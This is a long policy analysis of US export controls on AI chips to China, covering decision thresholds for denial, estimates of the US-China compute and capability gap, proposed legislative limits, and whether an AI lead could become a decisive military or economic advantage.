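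The calculation also shows how to turn a probability into a reading on an indicator. Starting from 5%, an observation has to be about 2.1 times likelier under the weapon picture to raise p to 10%, and about 8.4 times likelier to raise it to 31%. If officials think a doubling of research speed is twice as likely under the weapon picture, and a fivefold increase nine times as likely, then the 10% threshold lies just above a doubling and the 31% threshold a little below a fivefold increase. These ratios are the weakest part of the exercise. A doctor can estimate them from thousands of earlier patients, but there are no earlier AI revolutions to count, so officials have to rely on argument and judgment.

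Some indicators aren't worth paying for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that seeking more evidence makes sense when deciding with it has a higher expected value than deciding now, after allowing for the cost of getting it. An indicator can't change the decision if no reading could move p across the threshold. For example, a jump in research speed that raises p from 5% to 17% is useless by itself to a government whose threshold is 31%, though it may matter when combined with other evidence.

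### False alarms and missed alarms

Of the 230 alarms in the example, 190 were false because AI was still a general-purpose technology when the government saw the jump. In another 10 cases, AI was a weapon but no jump appeared to raise an alarm. Even though more than four in five alarms are false, acting on them is right if denial works perfectly. Needless denial loses 190 × 10 = 1,900, while justified denial averts a loss of 40 × 90 = 3,600. If denial averts only a quarter of that loss, it saves 900, which is less than 1,900, so the government should ignore the alarm.

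Raising a threshold gives officials fewer false alarms but makes them miss more real dangers. Wynants and colleagues show how large this tradeoff can be even with an unusually good test. Among 1,000 patients like those in their data, 41% of whom had cancer, a threshold of 6% would miss about 8 cancers and flag about 230 benign tumors. A threshold of 31%, which produces the fewest errors overall, would miss about 49 cancers and flag about 89 benign tumors. Yet the 6% threshold does less than half as much harm under their weights of 80 for a missed cancer and 5 for a false alarm, because most of its errors are false alarms. They therefore reject the idea that a statistician can read the best threshold off the data, since the threshold with the fewest errors can be the wrong choice when one mistake is much worse than the other.

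### When one indicator is not enough

No single indicator measures every quantity in the rule. Research feedback mostly helps estimate p. Commoditization mostly helps estimate e, since denial averts little if the rival can buy an equivalent elsewhere. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* covers a similar case, in which the decision to treat depends on both the probability of disease and how the patient values their present health. The threshold is then a boundary between two regions, and a doctor needs both numbers to know which side the patient is on.

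For AI, the decision to deny depends on both p and e. A government that put p at 46%, far above either threshold in the worked example, would still be wrong to deny if commoditization had reduced e to 0.05, because the threshold would then be 69%. An alarming reading on research feedback therefore justifies denial only if there is also some evidence that denial would still work.

A government can also use several indicators to estimate p itself. Suppose that a second indicator, like the first, appears in 80% of weapon cases and 20% of general-purpose cases, and that the two are independent within each picture. If both appear, p rises from 5% to 46%. If only one appears, they cancel out and p stays at 5%. A government that acts only when both appear will catch 64% of weapon cases and raise a false alarm in 4% of general-purpose cases. One that acts when either appears will catch 96% and raise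 a false alarm in 36%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Higher scores on coding tests and faster AI research may both come from the same new model, in which case the second observation adds little to the first. Officials who count ten related benchmarks as ten separate pieces of evidence will become overconfident.

### Starting and stopping

A government that followed the rule exactly would reverse itself whenever p crossed the threshold. If p hovered around 10%, moving to 12% after one model release and 8% after the next, the government would impose and lift controls several times a year. With each change, companies write off stock, customers look for steadier suppliers, and officials have to draft and explain new rules. Nvidia's H20 write-off came from a ban that lasted only about three months.

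The remedy is to set a higher threshold for starting denial than for ending it. Let K be the cost of switching in either direction. With C = 10, L = 90 and e = 1, the expected gain from denial is 100p − 10. If K is 3, starting denial is worthwhile only when that gain exceeds 3, which means p is above 13%. Ending denial is worthwhile only when continuing it would lose more than 3, which means p is below 7%. Between 7% and 13%, the government should keep whichever policy is already in place.

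In general, denial should start at (C + K)/(C + eL) and stop at (C − K)/(C + eL). The gap widens as denial becomes less effective. With e = 0.25, denial should start at 40% and stop at about 22%. These formulas treat each switch as the last one, and a government that expects to learn a lot soon may have reason to wait even longer before switching.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) also has two thresholds, but for a different purpose. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. A government could similarly spend more on intelligence and measurement while p is between its own two thresholds.

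### Objections to the rule

Two pictures are not enough, because AI might, for example, transform the economy as slowly as electricity did and still give a large advantage to the army that adopts it first. Suppose this third picture has a probability of 40% and denial has a net benefit of 10 there. Suppose also that the weapon picture has a probability of 5%, with perfect denial worth 90, and the general-purpose picture has the remaining 55%. Denial then has an expected gain of 4.5 + 4 and an expected loss of 5.5, so it is the better policy. An analyst who had lumped the third picture in with the general-purpose one would have seen a p of 5%, below the 10% threshold, and advised against denial.

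So the rule still applies in a longer form, which is to add up the gain or loss from denial under each picture, weighted by its probability, and deny if the total is positive. There may also be possibilities nobody has thought of, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the problem of unawareness. These could favor either policy, so they are mainly a reason to distrust the answer when p is close to the threshold.

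A harder objection is that nobody can put a number on p. When evidence is too thin to support a single probability, many decision theorists use a range instead. If officials can say only that p is between 3% and 20%, the rule still gives a clear answer when the threshold is 31%, because the whole range is below it. But if the threshold is 10%, it falls inside the range, so officials need a further principle, and their decision can depend on which one they choose.

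One option is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. With perfect denial, supplying the rival loses 18 at worst (if p is 20%) and denial loses 9.7 at worst (if p is 3%), so this rule favors denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "arguably much too cautious", since it ignores everything except the worst case. Hill (2018) argues that decisions should take into account how confident the decision-maker is in their beliefs. In such a theory, how confident someone must be in a belief before acting on it may depend on the choice they face. A government might then act on a rough estimate of p when it reviews one shipment, but consider a much wider range of values before it cuts off a whole country.

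A rule that forbids every risk of catastrophe might forbid both spreading AI and denying it to rivals, because denial might also carry a small risk of catastrophe, for instance by making a war more likely. This is a problem for the view, which some people would hold, that a rival's decisive advantage is so terrible that no probability of it is acceptable. In the formula, that view makes L enormous and lowers the threshold to almost zero.

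Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them while estimates are this unreliable. They also point out that a fixed limit gives people an incentive to produce conveniently low estimates. An agency that wants a sale approved would have that incentive. The same seems true for p. The formula is probably most useful for working out how likely the weapon picture would have to be for denial to make sense, because people who can't agree on p may still agree that it is well above or below that level.

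The last objection is that policy changes p. If many countries run comparable systems, no single one is likely to gain a decisive advantage, so diffusion could make the weapon picture less likely to come true. Denial could make it more likely by driving a rival into a crash military program. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, the best known, works only if the states of the world don't depend on the choice. Richard Jeffrey's version drops that requirement and uses the probability of each outcome given the choice.

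This can reverse the result. If e is 0.25 and p is 35% when the government supplies its rival, p is above the 31% threshold and the basic rule recommends denial. But if denial would raise p to 45%, the expected loss from denial is 0.45 × 67.5 + 0.55 × 10, or about 36, compared with 31.5 from supplying the rival. Officials can avoid the problem by defining the pictures by facts that export policy can't change, such as how much AI can technically speed up research. The effects of policy on the rival's behavior then belong in L, e and C, which become harder to estimate.

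## Measuring a national lead in AI

Analysts mostly use three measures of a national lead in AI:

- The compute ratio is one country's total AI compute divided by another's.
- The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has today.
- Share of world use is how much of the world's AI use runs on one country's models.

The size of the US lead over China in 2026 depended on the measure. The United States had roughly ten times China's compute, and without large chip exports to China that ratio was likely to hold or grow. Yet the best Chinese models were only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese models already accounted for most usage of the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures.

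All of this can be true at once because a follower can build good models with less compute by learning from the leader's discoveries, and can win customers with a model that is slightly worse but much cheaper. DW reports that Chinese developers, lacking enough of the best chips, focused on "good enough" open models, which Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices now widely use.

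Share of use is the hardest of these to measure, though it matters most if the general-purpose picture is true. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who shop around on price, whereas OpenAI's own products have around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. And nobody can count what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

### Chips made in a single year

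In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how many AI chips the United States and China would each gain in 2026. IFP counts chips in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, and expects American firms to produce 6.89 million and Chinese firms 167,000. A quarter of the American chips would go to partner countries, leaving 5.17 million for the United States. With no exports or smuggling to China, the ratio of American to Chinese gains would be 31 to 1.

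The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50 percent for other Chinese chipmakers. Using the lower forecast instead of the average would make the ratio about 56 to 1, and using the higher one would make it about 22 to 1.

IFP then asked what would happen if Nvidia sold China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price.

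| What happens in 2026 | US new compute for each unit of China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11–12 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 3.3–4.0 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 1.7–2.4 |
| All American chipmakers sell China 45% of their planned output | 0.9–1.6 |

The lower number in each range assumes that factories can't make extra chips, so every chip for China is one fewer for someone else. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls.

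Six weeks later, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) did the same for the H200 and put the ratio without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49. Unlike Hopper and Chinese chips, Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is up to three times as fast as using 8-bit numbers but less precise. The range reflects uncertainty about whether American labs will learn to use 4-bit calculation fully. The ratio is 49 if they do and 21 if they stay with 8-bit. The earlier figure of 31 used TPP, which counts only part of the speed gain from 4-bit calculation.

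With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 under 8-bit calculation, or between 6.7 and 2.1 under 4-bit. (IFP's executive summary puts the bottom of the range at 1.2, and its main text attaches 4-bit calculation to both ranges, though only the higher one fits.)

Actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia sold China about 80,000 Hopper chips in its third fiscal quarter, or about 20,000 B300-equivalents, which hardly affects the ratio. If IFP's production forecasts were right, the ratio for 2026 is probably closest to the smuggling case, around 11 to 1.

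### The installed stock

These ratios cover one year's new chips. A country's total compute also includes chips from earlier years, and China bought many before the controls tightened. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a commentary from April, puts the ratio of installed compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

Installed compute is easy to confuse with the compute added by new chips. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites IFP for the claim that unrestricted exports would cut the American advantage in "installed" compute to between 1.2 and 5 times, but IFP's estimate covered only new chips.

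Suppose, for example, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. The United States then adds 20 units in a year, tripling its stock, as Epoch AI estimates the world did in 2025. If new chips are split 31 to 1 in favor of the United States, China adds about 0.6 units, and the American lead in total compute grows from 10 to 1 to about 18 to 1. If the split is 11 to 1, the lead barely changes. At 4 to 1 it falls to 5 to 1, and at 1.3 to 1 it falls to about 1.8 to 1. So Phillips-Robins overstates the effect of exports, but not by much, because most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

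Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) allows a rough check on the stock of AI compute. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, but it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total. Including them lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1, with a range of roughly 6 to 1 to 11 to 1 across Epoch's smuggling estimates.

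ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead starts from demand, estimating how much AI computing China does. It then has to assume what share of the country's chips are in use at any moment. Its central guess is 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%, and each percentage point changes the estimate of China's compute by about 186,000 H100 equivalents. Nobody outside China, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows the share to within a few percentage points.

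### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually estimate the lag by giving the same tests to both countries' models and comparing release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty.

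CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and gave it a score of about 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On this scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. However, CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is one of the two competitors.

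Other estimates are mostly shorter than eight months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched an American one from six months earlier. On hacking skills alone, the lag was four months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also tested hacking and found the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models since 2023 have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

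In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat some leading American models in a popular ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) prematurely suggested that the American lead might be gone. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 much worse at hacking than the newest American models, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall and probably six.

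The lag may have grown since then. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7% (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). Bloomberg's analysts estimated it at 6% in June, down from 9% a month earlier (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3% (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

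Test scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap on an easy test shrinks even if the leader's advantage is growing. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Averaging many easy tests with a few hard ones will therefore produce a small gap.

Measuring the lead in months also has problems. CAISI's figure is how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. A government considering denial wants to know how long China will need to reach today's American level. The two are equal only if China moves as fast as the United States did. At half that speed, China would need 16 months to match eight months of American progress. Capability also rises in jumps as labs release new models, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model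 with the American one just above it, or the one just below, or fit a smooth line through them all. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth line, and CAISI also fits one.

The amount of progress in a month also varies. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag is about 3.5 points at the slower pace and 8 at the faster one. This is what thezvi means by "the months are denser now". A lag can therefore get shorter in months while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

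Most of these estimates are also based only on public models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to everyone in June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Counting from April adds two months to the American lead, though only for skills where the restricted model was ahead. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% at building attacks on known flaws in browser software, compared with 41% for the best public model and 21% for GLM-5.2. It scored 80% at rewriting programs, hardly better than GPT-5.5.

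Chinese labs presumably hold some models back as well. For national security, the relevant comparison is between the best models that each government's own agencies can use, and outsiders can't test those models.

### Turning compute into months

A compute ratio implies a lag if algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore match the leader's current models once algorithms are ten times as efficient. For a ratio of R, the wait in years is

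ln R / ln 6.

When R is 10, that is 2.30/1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the follower's own compute also triples each year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year (6 × 3). The formula becomes ln R / ln 18, and the wait falls to just under 10 months.

| Compute ratio | Lag if only algorithms improve | Lag if the follower's compute also triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months |
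| 4 to 1 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 8 to 1 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10 to 1 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 20 to 1 | 20 months | 12 months |

Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, three to five months. A huge advantage in chips therefore produces a fairly modest lead in time.

Even these lags are longer than the ones testers observe. For a lag of seven months, Epoch's average, the formula gives a compute ratio of only about 5 to 1 if China's compute triples each year, and about 3 to 1 if it doesn't grow. Some of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

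National compute totals can mislead because individual companies train the models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all of China had, including smuggled chips. But about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers. A Chinese lab that used less of its compute for customers could come closer to OpenAI's research compute than the national totals suggest, and Beijing could help by concentrating chips in one company.

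The formula also assumes that the follower gets every algorithmic improvement at once and nothing more. Distillation gives the follower an additional boost, while secrecy slows its access to improvements. If American labs stopped publishing and Chinese algorithms improved only threefold a year, a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean a lead of 25 months if China's compute did not grow, or 13 months if it did. Some improvements may also work only at a scale the follower can't reach.

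China's compute has probably not tripled each year either. Epoch finds that China's share of the world total has been falling, so its compute must have grown more slowly than the rest of the world's. That would put the answer between the two columns. The sixfold rate could also change, and if AI systems sped up research for the leader alone, the formula would no longer work.

A lag in months measures only what the best model can do. If China reached today's American level in ten months, it would still have far fewer chips to run the model on, and that gap would not close as long as the United States kept adding chips as fast as China did.

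### Proposed limits

The second Trump administration has partly revived the pre-2022 aim of staying a generation or two ahead, by allowing China to buy chips about 18 months behind the best. Such a rule is easy to check, and companies know what they may sell. But it does not account for quantity. IFP estimates that a Chinese lab with H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. The rule also lets China buy better chips whenever Nvidia improves its own, whether or not Chinese firms progress. And a generation is no longer a fixed amount of time, because Nvidia now releases one about every year instead of every two or three years.

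John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, proposed limiting China's total computing power instead. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he asked the department to hold that total to 10% of America's and to allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities. Officials would approve or refuse each license according to how much the sale added to China's total, and sales would stop if America's lead fell below 10 to 1.

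Moolenaar wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", in which China links many weaker chips into powerful clusters. A limit on total computing power addresses this problem better than any limit on single chips. Like Lutnick, he also wanted to keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware.

The threshold is hard to apply because it falls within the range of estimates for the stock ratio, which runs from 9 to 12. Whoever picked the estimate would therefore decide whether Nvidia could sell. AI Frontiers points out that American spy agencies aren't set up to gather this sort of commercial intelligence, and that one mistake in a yearly assessment would affect a whole year of orders for chips that last several years.

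The letter is also unclear about whether the 10% applies to installed compute or to each year's new chips. A limit on new chips would have allowed about 1.3 million H200s in 2026, based on IFP's production figures and assuming no smuggling, while a limit on installed compute might have allowed none.

Moolenaar's April 2026 bill, the SCALE Act, is stricter. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, officials would presumptively deny any license that took adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the American total, a ratio of 20 to 1 in the United States' favor. The draft text, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (Moolenaar, 2026), counts chips that adversaries rent abroad and includes Russia and Iran as well as China among those adversaries. For the American total, it counts only hardware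 located in the United States for use there.

China is already over the limit by current estimates, so the bill would at first ban nearly all sales of American hardware to it. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably function as a weapon may welcome that, since a strict limit leaves room for error in the estimates. But the U.S. Congress also lists keeping adversaries reliant on American hardware among the bill's aims, and a near-ban would make that difficult.

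AI Frontiers takes the administration's wish to export as given and suggests a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, with exported chips no better than China's own widely available ones. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without passing on to China the benefits of America's faster progress in chip design. By the conversion above, moving from 10 to 1 to 8 to 1 would shorten the US lead by only about a month, if the estimates are right. But if the true ratio is already 8 to 1, the proposal leaves no room for further exports. The suggested ratio also seems to be based on today's ratio, and neither AI Frontiers nor Moolenaar shows that falling just below the threshold would cause any particular harm.

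A fixed ratio also lets China's compute grow as fast as America's. If the American stock triples, a 10-to-1 rule allows China's to triple too. That is acceptable if the danger is that China will overtake the United States, but it doesn't protect against a particular capability, such as an AI system that can break into military networks, because China would eventually get enough compute for it even if the ratio never changed.

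## When a lead is large and lasting enough to justify denial

A lead of seven months, or of ten times the compute, justifies denial only if the leader can do something with it before the rival catches up. The case for withholding AI as a weapon has four premises:

- The leader can turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage.
- It can do so before the lead runs out.
- Denial lengthens the lead by a useful amount.
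- The rival can't cancel the extra time by theft, sabotage or attack.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only about a 24% chance.

### Comparing two times

A lead is long enough to justify denial if it outlasts the conversion time, which is the time the leader needs to turn the lead into an advantage. The threshold is therefore not a fixed number of months. A one-month lead is enough for a cyberweapon that wins in a week, but a ten-year lead is too short if the advantage depends on rebuilding an army over 15 years.

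Denial changes the outcome only if the conversion time falls between the lag without denial and the lag with it. Suppose denial would extend the lag from seven months to 12. It would then matter only if the leader needs between seven and 12 months to convert its lead, because a faster leader would succeed without denial and a slower one would fail even with it. If officials think any conversion time up to five years is equally likely, the chance that denial matters is 5 in 60, or about 8%. If they think any time up to 20 months is equally likely, the chance is 25%.

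The relevant lag may also be shorter than the one testers measure, because a rival needs only a defense against the leader's AI or a way to deter its use, not an AI that matches it.

### What a lead could win

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". A government might think denial worthwhile for a much smaller advantage, such as a better chance in a war over Taiwan, but the prospect of domination makes the possible loss look so enormous.

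In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think a state could reach that level if it alone had superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks). They worry less about any one weapon than about such a state's ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else. The state might even escape nuclear deterrence.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about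 the outcome can outbid a strong one. AI would change this only if it enabled a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and he thinks both are unlikely.

Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The military argument therefore seems to give the United States a stronger reason to avoid falling behind than to expect dominance.

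A country might also become dominant just by growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a model in which AI lets an economy turn its output into more labor, so bigger economies grow faster and the biggest eventually produces nearly everything. But the United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow them, it would need more than half. Forethought considers reaching that share plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

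The more serious obstacle is copying. To prevent it, Washington would have to block many sales that American companies wanted to make. Much of the new manufacturing would probably also be abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objects that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country whose AI made progress 100 times faster than normal.

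### Leads that fade and leads that grow

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated 4,000 contests in which one economy had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months over another, and tracked the gaps in technology, use of AI and hardware for 20 years. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the remaining gaps bigger. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

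The most important factor was whether a technological lead made itself grow, as it might if AI sped up AI research. That feedback was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the strength of the feedback from between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, so about five runs in eight assumed from the start that a lead would widen itself.

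Even with this feedback, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. That is far longer than a seven-month lag, but the follower in these runs kept falling further behind. A government therefore has to compare the conversion time with the lag it expects in the future as well as today's lag.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive for about four years. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan and may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though it is unclear whether Stalin wanted to attack. But it gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover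 of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself force a surrender. President Truman also didn't want to start another war. The conversion time was longer than four years, partly because production was slow and partly because the United States was unwilling to use the bomb.

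The United States guarded its nuclear technology strictly, but this probably did little to delay other countries' bombs. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already passed on the design that the first Soviet bomb copied. American officials also misjudged how much of their lead remained. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

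A lead in AI could be much quicker to use than a lead in nuclear weapons was. Bombs needed scarce plutonium or uranium and did not help design better bombs, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto thousands of chips and put it to work on research. But an AI lead would also have to be used far faster, because an American president today is only months ahead of a rival with a nuclear arsenal, while Truman had a four-year lead over a rival without nuclear weapons.

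### How much time denial adds

If sales to China would reduce the American compute advantage from 10:1 to 4:1, blocking them would add four to six months to the lead, based on the conversion from compute to months. Those months could be valuable if the conversion time is about a year, but they are nearly worthless if it is a decade.

Anything that needs new hardware seems more likely to take years. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, production methods and thousands of decisions about how the armed forces should use it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to integrate very advanced AI. Cyberattacks are the main exception. Fearon thinks AI that protected one side's networks while disabling the other's could greatly help conventional forces in the short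 run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Theft could erase those extra months at once. Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Chip controls would still limit how widely China could run the stolen model, but controls on the models themselves would have failed.

Sytsma also simulated denial, though in his runs the follower restricts the leader, so the results apply only loosely here. A medium-strength package of restrictions, imposed once the leader had five times the follower's income, prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 6% of runs with it. Acting earlier helped, but denial still worked worst against the fastest kind of lead, the kind that most worries supporters of denial.

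### Sabotage

A rival that expects to lose may act before it is overtaken. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance. This sabotage could escalate from covertly corrupting training runs to bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

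Sabotage limits how much of a lead the leader can use. The usable lead is the lag, plus the months that denial adds, minus the months that theft and sabotage take away. If denial adds five months but provokes sabotage that takes away six, it shortens the usable lead.

A rival would have targets to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that security at most labs is lax. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. AI improves gradually, so a rival has no obvious moment to act, as it would with an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. A company can also rebuild a data center. And the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk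 of nuclear war.

States may also misjudge how close a rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials because its progress came partly from better algorithms, which are harder to see than chips. A state with poor information could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a more basic objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project because giving it up would lose roughly as much as sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because the leader would have to spend money and time protecting itself. Their reply doesn't show that MAIM would keep the peace, but it weakens the case for denial,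 because delaying the leader by a few months could use up everything that chip controls had gained.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* when two countries would race even though both would be better off going slower. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to safety.

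The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both pay c, the expected cost of accidents, misuse or war. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to normal pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
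| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%, that gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. With c at 5, a country that accelerates alone gets 77 instead of 70, so both accelerate and end up with 65 each. With c at 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 62, so both can stay at the normal pace and get 70 each. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it would bear c whether or not it accelerated.

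In a second version, the countries invest over many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the countries earn more at the normal pace in the meantime. The result could also change if following is better than leading, if the two countries perceive the risks differently, or if two accelerating countries create more danger than one. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

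Neither country in Abraham and colleagues' model can deny anything to the other, but lowering B, the loser's gain from adopting the winner's technology, can represent denial. Suppose c is 15. When B is 40, accelerating alone gains 12, which is less than c, so restraint is possible. If the winner will withhold its AI, B falls to zero, the gain rises to 20, and both countries race.

Denial that really slows the rival can instead reduce both sides' incentive to hurry. If hurrying raises the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the leader gains only 0.05 × 60 = 3. The rival also has little to gain, because hurrying barely changes its odds. The worst policy is therefore one that threatens to shut the rival out without slowing it much.

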